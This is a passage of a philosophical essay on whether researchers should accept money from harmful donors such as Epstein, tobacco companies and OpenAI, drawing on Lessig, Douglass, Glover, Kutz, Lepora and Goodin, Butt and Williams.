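Lessig, a friend of Ito's, tried to explain in an essay that September why he had signed a petition in Ito's support. The essay sorts donors into four types, which The Harvard Crimson and Philanthropy Daily describe between them:

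- Type 1 donors are people whose wealth "comes from nothing but doing good". The singer Taylor Swift is one of the examples.
- Type 2 donors are companies that may do good or harm, such as Google or Facebook.
- Type 3 donors are criminals, like Epstein, who made their money in other ways.
- Type 4 donors made their money by doing harm, like the Sacklers or the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds.

Lessig worried that donors like Epstein would use their gifts to launder their reputations. He argued that a university that takes money from a criminal should do so only anonymously, because anonymity denies the donor the credit. In *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*, Köver and Fanta quote him calling the Media Lab's secrecy "exactly the opposite" of a moral failing, though most critics took it as a sign of guilt.

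Lessig still concluded that Ito should not have taken the money. The New York Times ran its interview with him under a headline that suggested otherwise, and Lessig sued for defamation. On the website about the lawsuit, *LESSIG v NYT*, he sums up the essay as saying that "it was a mistake" to take Epstein's money "even if anonymous", because of the risk of exposure. The essay calls the gifts "a ticking time bomb" because people at the Media Lab would suffer if they found out that a paedophile had helped to support them. Lessig later told The Harvard Crimson that exposure would also hurt Epstein's victims, and that the secret was very unlikely to last.

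This argument is about expected harm, and it fits the formula well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exposure would do 200 units of harm and has a 30% chance of happening. Secrecy then removes 25 units of harm to reputation but adds 60 units of expected harm. The vice presidents knew that the gifts might become public, but Braceras and colleagues found that they had not adequately considered how this would affect people at MIT.

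The philosopher Kate Manne, quoted by Köver and Fanta, was angry that the essay never mentioned the girls whom Epstein had abused. Santa Clara University's *Tainted Donors, Tainted Dollars* objects that the decision to keep the gifts anonymous rested on Ito's private reasoning, which nobody tested in public. The same criticism applies to my formula, because in any real case the person best placed to estimate its figures is usually the person who wants the grant.

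Anonymity is an even worse solution for industry grants. Hiding a betting company's name would keep it from getting credit for funding a gambling study, but because of the funding effect, readers need to know that the company paid. So a researcher who takes industry money has to name the funder and accept any boost to the company's reputation.

### Those who cause the harm should pay

Another argument for taking the money is that it is fair. People who cause a harm, or a serious risk of one, owe something towards reducing it. Research is one way to reduce it, so a risky industry ought to pay for the research. If researchers turn its money away, taxpayers and charities have to pay instead, though they did nothing to cause the problem. Many people accept this reasoning about a factory that poisons a river, and it seems to apply equally well to a casino or a software company.

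The non-profit foundation that controls the AI developer OpenAI has committed an initial $250 million to research on how AI affects jobs and to helping workers who may lose theirs, according to CNA's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. If AI puts people out of work, it is hard to see why a charity for the homeless should pay to study the problem while OpenAI's owners pay nothing.

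But the argument shows only that the industry should pay, not that it should decide how much, to whom and for what. A factory owner who owes compensation for a poisoned river does not normally get to pick which villagers receive it. OpenAI's foundation held a stake worth $130 billion when the company restructured last year, and $250 million is about 0.2% of that. The foundation has promised much larger sums for other work, and 0.2% may be the right amount for this problem, but the foundation alone set it.

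A tax or compulsory levy would satisfy the argument better. A commenter on Herzog's article about university funding proposed, roughly, that companies should pay a lot of tax and public universities should use the revenue for research that anyone can use. The companies would then have no say over the results and would get no credit for generosity, which seems right, because paying what one owes is not generous.

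Defenders of voluntary grants can reply that many places have no such levy and refusing a grant does not create one. This reply works as long as the grant does not make a levy less likely. If a company gives $1 million a year and thereby persuades a government not to impose a $10 million levy, accepting the grant has reduced what the polluter pays. A researcher who relies on this argument should therefore be willing to support a levy in public, even if the company would dislike it.

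### Somebody else will take it

Researchers probably use the no-difference argument most among themselves. Its premises are that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse, and that if one researcher refuses a company's money, another will accept it. Its conclusion is that accepting the money makes nothing worse and so is not wrong.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 article, which has an authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* ("It makes no difference whether I act this way or another"; Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks that nobody should develop chemical weapons but takes a job doing so because somebody else would otherwise take it. Most people don't take this excuse seriously, since it would also cover a hired killer or a concentration camp guard. But Glover argues that anyone who judges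 acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails. The question has to describe the act fully, including the fact that somebody else would step in. If we ask, "What if every scientist took such a job when an equally able scientist would otherwise take it?", the answer is still that nothing would change.

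Glover finds a better reply in the side effects of accepting the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may also have a small influence on colleagues, while disappointed applicants for the job would have had none. The scientist can then campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. And doing work they despise can damage people's self-respect, which they need to behave well in the rest of their lives. The same points apply to grants. For example, fewer people will listen to a professor's call for higher cigarette taxes if the professor has a tobacco grant.

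Small influences can also build on each other, in what Glover calls spirals. In a run on a currency, for example, every sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. Similarly, if three respected departments turn down a gambling company, a fourth may find it embarrassing to accept. Nobody can predict where a spiral will begin, so a researcher should give some weight to the chance of starting one.

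Glover does not think side effects always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Bernard Williams's well-known chemist is in much the same position, but Williams uses him to argue that integrity matters as well as results. So Glover thinks the no-difference argument sometimes succeeds, though much less often than people who use it suppose.

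People often confuse the claim that somebody else will step in with the claim that one grant makes only a tiny difference. Glover answers the second claim with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit now noticeably harms any one villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch. If 100 university grants together make a drinks company respectable enough to delay a health warning by 100 days, each grant accounts for about a day. The story doesn't answer the first claim, because if somebody else will step in, a bandit who stays at home is replaced by another.

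The no-difference argument also weakens the argument from good use. In the example with an 80% chance of other funding, suppose that another team would certainly take the company's money. The company then gets the reputational benefit either way, so we no longer subtract 25 for it, and the result changes from −15 to 20 − 10 = 10, in favor of accepting. However, this result still credits the first researcher with the benefit of 20, which does not depend on them if the other team's work would be just as good. The two arguments are consistent only if the other team would do worse work, for example by letting the company decide what to publish.

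Herzog, who works in the Netherlands and helped write the statement by the European science academies, calls the situation a "huge coordination problem". One university's refusal achieves little if others accept, and each can use that as a reason to accept too. Public money is scarce, and many universities judge researchers by how much funding they bring in. The academies' statement says that refusing industry money should not harm anyone's career, but Herzog admits that in many places it does.

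This can leave everyone worse off. In another invented example, ten universities can each take a grant worth 10 to them. Every grant accepted reduces public trust in all ten, a loss of 3 for each university.

| What the universities do | Result for a university that accepts | Result for a university that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One accepts, nine refuse | 7 | −3 |
| Five accept, five refuse | −5 | −15 |
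| All ten accept | −20 | – |
| All ten refuse | – | 0 |

Each university gains 7 by accepting, whatever the others do. But if they all accept, each ends up at −20, whereas each would get 0 if they all refused. They would therefore all benefit from an agreement to refuse. A university that broke the agreement would be like someone who stops helping to push a car uphill, an example Glover takes from Lyons. Stopping is unfair because the others then have to push harder.

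Epstein's gifts show the problem on a small scale. Harvard barred his donations after his guilty plea, as Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* recounts, but he could still give to MIT, in the same city. This is at least as good an argument that the two universities should have talked to each other as it is that refusals are pointless. Herzog hopes that universities will coordinate their responses but calls this "a tall order". Until they do, somebody else will often take the money that one university refuses, partly because so many people accept money on the assumption that somebody else would.

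### Vetting as endorsement

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, makes a more unusual argument in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). He opposes vetting donors to journalism for their politics or business practices. If a newsroom bans some donors, he argues, readers may doubt that it can cover those donors fairly, and may assume it approves of the ones it accepts. He thinks independent journalism should avoid both impressions. Tofel would have been happy to take money from the Koch family, whose political giving is notorious among American liberals.

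The argument applies quite well to researchers who study an industry. If a public health department refuses one betting company's money on moral grounds and accepts another's, the first company can call the department's research biased, and the second can advertise that the department found it morally acceptable.

A policy of asking donors no questions has limits, though. ProPublica (2019) called refusing Epstein's money an easy case, although harder ones exist. Anyone who agrees has already started vetting donors, so accepting a gift implies at least a judgement that the donor is not as bad as Epstein. The policy also doesn't stop the public from seeing acceptance as approval of the donor, as the missionaries who took Rockefeller's money found out.

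A gambling researcher can also refuse money from all gambling companies because it creates a conflict of interest, without judging any company's character. A judge steps aside from a relative's trial for the same reason, without accusing the relative of anything. Such a rule doesn't endorse the remaining donors, because it isn't based on whether donors are good. Tofel's argument therefore works better against choosing donors on moral grounds than against refusing money from the industry one studies.

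Tofel is wary of the money in practice. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, partly through two organisations that have been Tofel's consulting clients. He does not object to how newsrooms are using it, but he thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards the gifts as marketing and public relations. He also thinks they may help the company resist regulation and taxation, both of which he considers urgent. He notes that OpenAI spent about as much on a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it gave newsrooms over several years through one of the two organisations.

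He also expects the money to stop, as it did when Facebook and Google lost interest in supporting news. The formula should count this dependence as a loss of independence, even if the donor never asks for anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* describes an arrangement in which reporters are supposed to build careers in newsrooms whose funding has an end date. An editor who hopes for a renewal in the third year has a reason to be careful about OpenAI during the second year.

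Tofel advises taking the money, disclosing it even when it arrives through an intermediary, leaving it out of any long-term plan, and spending correspondingly more on investigating the companies that gave it. The last part is demanding, because a university department that took a grant from an AI developer would have to commit to doing more research that the developer might not like.

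## Does accepting the money make a researcher complicit in the harm?

Tofel's advice assumes that people can take money from a company and keep criticising it. In 1846 Frederick Douglass told audiences across Britain that the Free Church of Scotland had shown the opposite. The Free Church had broken away from the established church in 1843 and was short of money. The next year it sent ministers to the United States, where they raised about £3,000, largely from Presbyterians in the slave states. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and still risked recapture, arrived in Scotland in January 1846 and made "Send back the money" the slogan of his speaking tour.

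Part of his case was about property. In a speech at Paisley that March, *The Relation of the Free Church to the Slave Church*, Douglass reasoned that his body was his own, so what his hands produced was his too, and a master who gave it to a church was giving away stolen goods. This is a good argument for giving the money up but an odd one for sending it back, since the slaveholders were the thieves. (In April, in *Send Back the Blood-Stained Money*, Douglass offered to use one minister's share of it to educate slaves.)

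Saunders-Hastings argues in the 2021 article on the campaign that his central claim was a different one, about how gifts distort political relationships and political judgement. An essay introducing the article, *Frederick Douglass and the Political Theory of Dirty Money*, describes the effects that Douglass had in mind. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The giver is taking part in a serious injustice that is still going on.
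2. Accepting the gift gives the public a reason to think that the injustice is not very serious, and so raises the giver's standing.
3. Keeping the gift gives the recipient a motive to excuse the giver, and makes the recipient's criticism easy to dismiss.
4. Respect for the people who commit an injustice, and silence about what they do, help it to continue.
5. Anyone who knowingly helps an injustice to continue shares responsibility for it.
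6. So a recipient who knowingly takes and keeps such a gift shares responsibility for the injustice.

Douglass had some evidence for this. A New Orleans newspaper praised Thomas Chalmers, the Free Church's most prominent leader, and Douglass read the praise aloud along with a notice from the same paper that described runaway slaves by their scars. Chalmers had also distinguished the character of a system from the character of the people whom circumstances had involved in it. At Newcastle, in *Slavery, The Free Church, and British Agitation Against Bondage*, Douglass compared this to denouncing the theft and sparing the thief, and said he believed Chalmers would never have made the argument without the £3,000. The ministers could not plead ignorance either. Bulldozia's *Dundee*, a transcript of one of the meetings, records that American abolitionists had begged them not to go to the South.

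### Clean hands and double standards

People who call for refusing money are often accused of puritanism, that is, of caring more about their own moral purity than about the good the money could do. This charge mostly doesn't apply to Douglass's argument, because its premises concern what happens to enslaved people, not the purity of the church. The argument from good use can take account of every effect he mentions, and he was adding a harm that the church had left out.

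A related charge is that treating coins as dirty is superstitious. In Dundee, Douglass imagined one of the fundraising ministers, George Lewis, visiting Thomas Auld, Douglass's former master. Auld invites Lewis to breakfast, sells Douglass at auction for $600 and gives Lewis part of the price for the cause of religious freedom in Scotland. Lewis takes it and says nothing about the sale. Saunders-Hastings points out that any superstition here lies in treating the money as separate from the auction that produced it.

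The charge that Douglass was a hypocrite is harder to answer. The whole British economy profited from slavery, and the Free Church's defenders asked why he was not attacking merchants. He replied that they were forgetting they were a church and talking like "a manufacturing corporation". He had a point, because the Free Church called slaveholders Christian brethren, while a merchant who buys cotton makes no claim about the planter's character. Douglass also never offered a general rule that he could have applied inconsistently. In an interview for APSR's *Conversations with Authors*, Saunders-Hastings contrasts this with how universities looked for clearer rules about donors after the Epstein scandal.

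Still, British cotton buyers probably did far more to keep slavery going than the church did by accepting £3,000 and offering kind words. A campaigner may reasonably choose the target that will attract the most attention, and a church that can return a known sum is a very good one. But that choice doesn't show that the church was guiltier than the cotton buyers.

The third premise is weaker than Douglass made it sound, and is safer as a claim about what usually happens. He told the Newcastle audience that Daniel O'Connell, the Irish nationalist leader, had turned away slaveholders' money. His modern editors cite a historian who found no record of this from the time and says O'Connell routinely accepted such donations. Yet O'Connell was one of Europe's best-known critics of American slavery, so taking the money does not always silence the recipient. Chalmers may also have believed in his distinction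 before anyone gave him anything, like Morganroth with his quick test for heart drugs.

The argument can apply to a cigarette company even though cigarettes are legal, because slavery was also legal in the states where the donors lived. The first premise requires that the company be committing an injustice. Hiding evidence that smoking kills was surely an injustice. Selling cigarettes to adults who know the danger is more doubtful, and many people would say that it wrongs nobody. A company that has so far only created a risk may satisfy the premise if the people in danger never agreed to the risk. If the first premise fails, there is no injustice for the recipient to share in. The grant could still bias the researcher's judgement, but that would be an ordinary drawback of the money, not complicity.

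### Joining in or helping

Douglass took the fifth premise for granted. Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to share responsibility for someone else's wrong, and two of their answers lead to different conclusions about accepting research grants.

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, describes a bank robbery in which a guard dies. One robber recruits a driver, who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the robber's police record but didn't. Kutz asks which of these people belong to the "they" who robbed the bank. His general principle is that anyone who intentionally takes part in what others do is accountable for it, however little difference they make. That seems to include the driver, who meant to help with a robbery, and exclude the dealer, who was careless but didn't mean to take part.

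The principle is most useful where no single person's act changed the outcome. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, applies it to the airmen who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. An airman could truthfully say that he had no effect on the number of dead, which Levine puts at 35,000. Levine thinks we should regard him as morally defective if he concluded from this that the deaths did not concern him.

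Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, put much more weight on causes. Goodin is a philosopher, and Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, an aid organisation whose staff often have to deal with people who commit atrocities. In their 2017 summary of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise*, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must have helped cause the wrong, or at least had the potential to. People who plan and commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may be less than complicit, because the pardon adds nothing to it.

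For Lepora and Goodin, knowingly contributing is enough. The helper need not want the wrong to happen or act jointly with the wrongdoer. How much blame the helper deserves then depends on four things:

- how bad the wrong is
- how far the helper is responsible for having contributed
- how large the contribution is
- how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

The size of a contribution depends on how close it is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it and how often the helper repeats it. A person can also be complicit without deserving blame. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives coercion as an example and notes that taking part in a lesser evil may be excusable.

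Each account has a well-known difficulty. If complicity requires a causal contribution, people whose individual acts seem to change nothing appear not to be complicit. Katz raises this problem about shoppers who buy from companies that behave badly. Some philosophers reply that the shoppers are joining in a group wrong, as Kutz's principle would require, but Katz doubts that buying something counts as joining anything. If we drop the causal condition, however, *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* points out that we would have no way to tell who is responsible in cases such as the greenhouse effect, where there may be no organisation or shared intention to go by.

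### A lung researcher's grant

Suppose a lung researcher accepts $600,000 from a cigarette company to find out why some patients' lungs scar after pneumonia. The researcher designs the study and may publish any result. Meanwhile, the company is lobbying against a law to cut smoking and misleading politicians about the evidence. We can treat this conduct as the wrong in which the researcher might be complicit.

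A grant leaves the company with less money to spend on lobbying. Financially, someone who buys a packet of cigarettes helps the company more than the researcher does. If the researcher contributes to the company's wrongdoing, it is through what the company gets in return, such as respectability or scientific results it can quote. Whether it gets anything in return varies from case to case.

| What happens | Complicit according to Kutz? | Complicit according to Lepora and Goodin? |
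|---|---|---|
| The company never mentions the grant to anyone | No | Probably not |
| The company mentions the grant to politicians, as the researcher expected | No | Yes, slightly |
| The researcher agrees to help the lobbying by giving a speech, which persuades nobody | Yes | Yes, if it might have persuaded somebody |
| The researcher agrees to produce misleading evidence for the lobbyists | Yes | Yes, seriously |

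The accounts disagree about the second row, which probably resembles many real grants. Under Kutz's principle, the researcher is not complicit, because the researcher means to study scarring and merely foresees what the company will do with the announcement. Under Lepora and Goodin's causal account, the researcher is complicit, because the researcher knows that the grant will help. A complicity argument against accepting ordinary tobacco grants therefore needs something like the causal account, as well as evidence that the grants help the company to do wrong.

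The causal account requires knowledge too, and not every researcher has had it. A biochemist who took money from the Council for Tobacco Research in the 1960s might sincerely have thought it was a scientific charity. A lung researcher who took tobacco money today could hardly claim the same ignorance, since the companies' documents have been public for decades.

A researcher who takes a grant can still contribute to the harm even if someone else would have taken it. A getaway driver cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the gang had a second driver waiting, because he drove the car. Similarly, a professor whose name wins over a wavering politician has contributed, even if a colleague's name would have worked just as well. But this argument works only for people whose contribution we can identify. If the company hands the politician a brochure with 200 professors' names in it, nobody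 can tell whether any particular name helped persuade him. The causal account has the same problem with Katz's shoppers. Kutz's principle avoids the problem, but only for professors who meant to help with the brochure.

Both accounts can apply to a lawful industry, but Lepora and Goodin's requires the researcher to contribute to a wrong. If selling cigarettes to informed adults wrongs nobody, then on their account helping to sell them isn't complicity. Kutz's principle covers harms as well as wrongs, so a researcher who joins a company's marketing campaign could share responsibility for the resulting illness even if the company was within its rights.

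Kutz's account is harder to apply to an industry that imposes only a risk. Suppose a factory with a 1% chance of exploding closes after 20 years without an accident. It did no harm, so the people who helped run it are accountable for something only if exposing the neighbours to the danger was wrong. If it was, Lepora and Goodin can treat the exposure as the wrong and ask how much each person contributed to it. An outside engineer who took the factory's money to make an explosion less likely would have reduced the danger, unless the engineer's work also persuaded the authorities to let the factory stay open.

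Complicity counts against taking the money, but other considerations can outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin call this kind of blame "pro tanto". If the scarring study would save thousands of patients and the announcement would help the lobbyists very little, the researcher can admit to being slightly complicit and still be right to take the money. Douglass could treat complicity as decisive because the wrong was slavery and a building fund was a poor reason to be complicit in it.

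### Gaining from a wrong without helping it

A researcher may gain from what a company did without having contributed to it. Philosophers use "benefiting from wrongdoing" to mean gaining from a wrong that one did not commit. The beneficiary need not have contributed to the wrong, which may have ended before they heard of it.

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. B, C and D work five hours a day and harvest 200 each. D secretly diverts the underground river to get more water, but mistakenly sends it to B. That autumn B harvests 400 kilos, while C and D get nothing. D commits suicide, and C will starve unless somebody gives him 200 kilos. Butt thinks B should provide them, even though A could spare them more easily, because B's extra 200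 kilos came from the same act that left C with nothing.

Butt also argues that beneficiaries can owe something even when the victim is in no danger of starving. If we condemn an injustice because of what it does to people, we should want its effects undone. Someone who calls it wrong but keeps the proceeds while the victim goes without does not seem to mean it. So the beneficiary should compensate the victim if the wrongdoer can't or won't. A beneficiary who knows all this and fails to act also wrongs the victim.

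The philosopher Robert Fullinwider objected to this sort of principle with the example of a man who pays builders in advance to resurface his drive. An enemy swaps the instructions, and the builders resurface his neighbour's drive instead. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour would be generous to pay for the work but has no obligation to. Butt replies that the example seems convincing because it offers only two choices, paying everything or paying nothing. If the work cost £500 but the neighbour would have paid only £200 for it, charging him £500 would leave him worse off than before and make him a victim as well. Butt thinks he owes £200, since paying that much would not leave him worse off.

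Butt's argument supports the lung researcher taking the money and using it for the victims at least as well as it supports refusal. Suppose that without the company's $600,000 the researcher would have had $400,000 from a charity. The gain is then $200,000 worth of research, and most of that goes on equipment and other people's salaries, so the researcher's personal gain is smaller still. More importantly, the duty Butt describes is to pass the gain on to the victims. Refusing the grant would leave the money with the company and give the victims nothing, whereas if the researcher takes it and finds a treatment that helps smokers, some of the company's profits will have gone to the people who suffered for them.

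The main duty also falls on the company, not the researcher. Butt holds that the wrongdoer should normally pay first, and a cigarette company, unlike D, is alive and solvent. However, Butt was writing about people who receive benefits involuntarily, whereas a researcher has to apply for a grant. Even Fullinwider allowed that people who knowingly and willingly benefit from a wrong might owe something. According to Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Avia Pasternak argues that such people can owe more than they gained.

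Other critics question who should receive the payment, or whether the beneficiary owes one at all. Unterreiner describes an objection from Tom Parr, who imagines a thief stealing the same amount from two people. The thief gives the first victim's money to an unsuspecting third person and spends the second victim's money on wine. On Butt's view, the third person owes something only to the first victim, although both suffered the same wrong and only luck determined whose money was given away. If Parr is right, the lung researcher need not spend the company's money on smokers and could help people who are worse off. Barry and Wiens (2014) complain that defenders of these duties have neglected cases where it is implausible that beneficiaries have them. Duus-Otterström (2017) argues more modestly in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* that innocent beneficiaries may have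 an extra reason to help the victims, partly because doing so may defeat the wrongdoer's plan.

Butt himself admits that the benefits of an injustice can spread so widely that repaying them is nearly impossible. For example, a government that taxes cigarettes gains from smoking, and so does a university laboratory funded by its grants.

The argument is harder to apply to lawful industries than the argument from complicity is. Butt calls it "crucial" that the gains and losses come from someone's wrongdoing. Butt (2014), in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, considers whether the principle could be extended to other cases where one person gains from another's loss. The principle hardly applies to a pure risk, because there are no victims yet to compensate. At most, a defender could say that people owe something to those they have put in danger, and it would be hard to say how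 much of that a grant-holder owes.

### The campaigner who gains from the deaths

Unterreiner's puzzle comes from the film *Thank You for Smoking*. On a television show, a tobacco lobbyist accuses Ron Goode, an anti-smoking campaigner, of wanting a 15-year-old cancer patient to die because deaths increase Goode's budget. The accusation is outrageous, but Goode's organisation does benefit when smoking kills more people. Sometimes the people who gain most from an injustice also oppose it most. If benefiting from injustice is wrong, is Goode doing wrong?

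Butt's principle does not obviously clear Goode, and Pasternak's seems to condemn him, since he could have worked in insurance. Unterreiner thinks both the motive and the use of the money matter. On this view, people act wrongly when they voluntarily accept the benefits of an injustice and intend to use the injustice mainly as a means to their own advantage. Unterreiner then imagines a second Goode, who celebrates in his diary each time teenage deaths rise, because the increase will pay for a holiday in Cancun. Both men do the same work, but only the second is exploiting the dead.

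Unterreiner uses the doctrine of double effect to justify treating the two differently. This old principle sometimes allows people to cause, as a side effect, something they may not aim at. In the standard example, a bomber attacks a military depot knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die. Many people think this can be permissible, but that killing the same 100 civilians to spread terror is not. The first Goode aims to stop smoking and accepts his salary as a side effect, while the second aims at the salary.

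This solution has a gap. The traditional doctrine also requires that the good effect not come about by means of the bad one. Unterreiner finds that a newspaper that gains readers by criticising an unjust president meets this condition, because its extra profits do not produce the criticism. But Goode's campaign is funded by donations that rise when smokers die, so the good he does seems to depend on the gain. A lung researcher with a tobacco grant has the same problem, since the company's profits pay for the study. The best fix is probably to count only personal enrichment as the bad effect. Money spent on microscopes would then not count, and the researcher would need to worry only about salary, travel and prestige.

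This makes Unterreiner's principle fairly lenient towards researchers, and it would be just as lenient if the industry were lawful or had so far created only a risk. The principle is also difficult to enforce, because a university can check how a researcher spends a grant but not why they wanted it, and most applicants want both to do some good and to get promoted.

The puzzle also shows that we can learn little about a grant from the gain alone. Take two lung researchers with equal budgets, one paid by a cigarette company and the other by a cancer charity. Both owe their careers to smoking, since they would probably be working on something else if everyone had given up cigarettes in 1960. Anyone who objects only to the first researcher must have a reason other than the gain, and the most obvious difference is that the cigarette company may get something in return.

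## Can integrity, or what acceptance expresses, justify refusing useful money?

Suppose the lung researcher's study is worth doing and the cigarette company gets nothing useful from funding it, because the grant wins over no politicians and sells no cigarettes. The argument from complicity is then weak, because the researcher adds nothing to the harm. Some people would still refuse the money. Their reason might be integrity, if they feel that taking it would go against everything they have worked for. Or they might object to what acceptance expresses, if they think it would be a compliment the company doesn't deserve.

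### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known defence of such a refusal is the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of George, which *Against Utilitarianism* retells in shortened form. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival with no scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

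George therefore has a better excuse than most people who say that somebody else will do it if they don't. If he takes the job, the weapons research will probably go more slowly and his family will be better off. Anyone who judges acts only by their results should tell him to accept.

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams doubts that side effects could change this answer, though Glover argued two years later that they sometimes do. He argues that George is too obscure to set an example, and that his guilt can't count for much, since by utilitarian standards he would have nothing to feel guilty about. Williams also complains that people accept very unlikely side effects when these support the respectable conclusion.

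Williams's own objection is that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George hates chemical weapons, yet he would have to work on them because a keen rival would otherwise take the job. Williams thinks it absurd to ask people to set aside a conviction on which they have built their lives just because someone else's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation. He calls this an attack on their integrity, in the literal sense that it separates them from the convictions their actions come from. The objection doesn't depend on George being miserable in the job. If he treated his opposition to chemical weapons as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, he would already have given it up.

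Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but he doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 innocent people. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. He leaves open why integrity seems to matter less here than in George's case. It may depend on whether we object to killing people only because we object to their being killed, or on the fact that the victims are right in front of Jim.

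George's story fits research grants less well than it seems to, because George would spend his days doing the very thing he opposes. The lung researcher would spend them studying scars, which nobody opposes, with money from a company the researcher dislikes. Whether taking it conflicts with the researcher's commitments depends on what those are. A doctor who has campaigned against cigarette companies for thirty years would be going against much of that life by accepting their money. But if the doctor has spent those years trying to cure lung disease, without thinking much about who makes cigarettes, refusing the grant might feel like a betrayal of that work in a way that accepting it would not.

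### Clean hands at other people's expense

Critics usually complain that George protects his own integrity while other people suffer for it. Glover called this a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. A patient with scarred lungs could make the same complaint about a researcher who turned down money for a promising study.

In 1973 Williams replied that calling a refusal squeamish adds nothing to the argument. Someone who calls George squeamish is asking him to think of his revulsion as a mere discomfort, like seasickness, when George thinks it is a sign that the job is wrong. He may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is.

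Williams's later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* gives a fuller reply, treating the complaint as one about motive. A man can act out of love for Isolde or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan, and only the second is self-indulgent. Similarly, giving is self-indulgent when the giver thinks about their own generosity rather than what somebody needs. Utilitarians can have this fault too. Someone who abandons a dependant for the general good may care mostly about being the kind of person who serves it.

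On this view, people show integrity by acting on what they care about most deeply, so integrity isn't itself a motive. George cares about chemical weapons, not about his integrity. The thought "not through me" isn't a motive either, since people can have it for different reasons. One may fear being morally tainted, which can look like cowardice, and another may simply hate what the laboratory does.

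This seems right, but it clears only some of the people who refuse, and Williams admits that it is hard to tell which motive someone has, even in one's own case. He suggests that people who lose a lot by refusing have less room to admire themselves. By that test, a professor with three other grants who announces a refusal on social media looks worse than one who closes a laboratory and tells nobody. George's case is mixed, since much of the hardship falls on his wife and children. A good motive also doesn't make a refusal right, because a sincere researcher can still be wrong to turn down a study that patients need.

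### Moral taint

Several philosophers think the fear of pollution has some basis. Gregory Mellema, drawing on Kwame Anthony Appiah's *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991), uses the term "moral taint" for cases in which people aren't responsible for a harm but their connection to it still counts against them. If someone merely encourages a friend to shoplift, for example, we may not hold them responsible for the shopkeeper's loss, but we may well think less of them.

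Appiah's essay appeared in a collection on group responsibility that used apartheid in South Africa as one of its examples. That example shows why someone might want the idea of taint. In the 1980s, campaigners urged pension funds to sell their shares in American companies that did business there. Ennis and Parkhill, in *South African Divestment* (1986), doubted that this would change much, because American corporate investment was only a small fraction of the South African economy. If they were right, a small shareholder did almost nothing to sustain apartheid and would achieve almost nothing by selling. Taint could still be a reason to sell, because it depends on the shareholder's connection with apartheid and not on the effect of holding or selling the shares.

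Manulak (2024), in *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement*, describes how campaigners appealed to disgust and presented apartheid as a disease that the world had to isolate. But people isolate a disease to stop it spreading, so even this argument was partly about results. It is harder to explain why a connection should matter if cutting it would help nobody.

Even if it does matter, it may not matter much. Hudson (1993), in *Collective Responsibility and Moral Vegetarianism*, thinks that factory farming is wrong, but also that the industry would never notice whether one customer bought a three-dollar basket of chicken wings every other week. The customer may still be tainted by belonging to the group that buys such food. Hudson takes from the philosophers Karl Jaspers and Larry May the idea that this sort of guilt concerns who people are rather than what they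 have done, and therefore concludes that getting rid of taint is desirable but not obligatory.

Hudson adds that the more a way of distancing oneself from a wrong risks harming others, the weaker the case for it. This limit matters more for grants than for chicken wings, because giving up a study of scarred lungs, unlike giving up wings, might endanger people. The idea of taint also needs a limit on which connections count, since the researcher's pension fund may own tobacco shares too.

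### What acceptance expresses

Refusing money can also be a symbolic protest. Thomas Hill's 1979 article *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence*, as Hudson describes it, defends such protest as a way for people to dissociate themselves from an evil, and argues that this need not be self-righteous. The protest can have this value even if nobody expects it to work. Hudson doubts that Hill would call it the only way to avoid sharing the blame.

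If refusing money can express condemnation, accepting it might express thanks or honour the donor. An opinion article in the Star Tribune suggests that people who accept money feel grateful and perhaps beholden, so a researcher might feel compromised by an oil company's grant even if it came with no conditions. Archer and Matheson argue in *When Artists Fall* that to honour people is to pick them out as people we ought to admire, and that honouring artists who have behaved immorally can condone what they did. Universities similarly honour donors, for instance by naming buildings after them.

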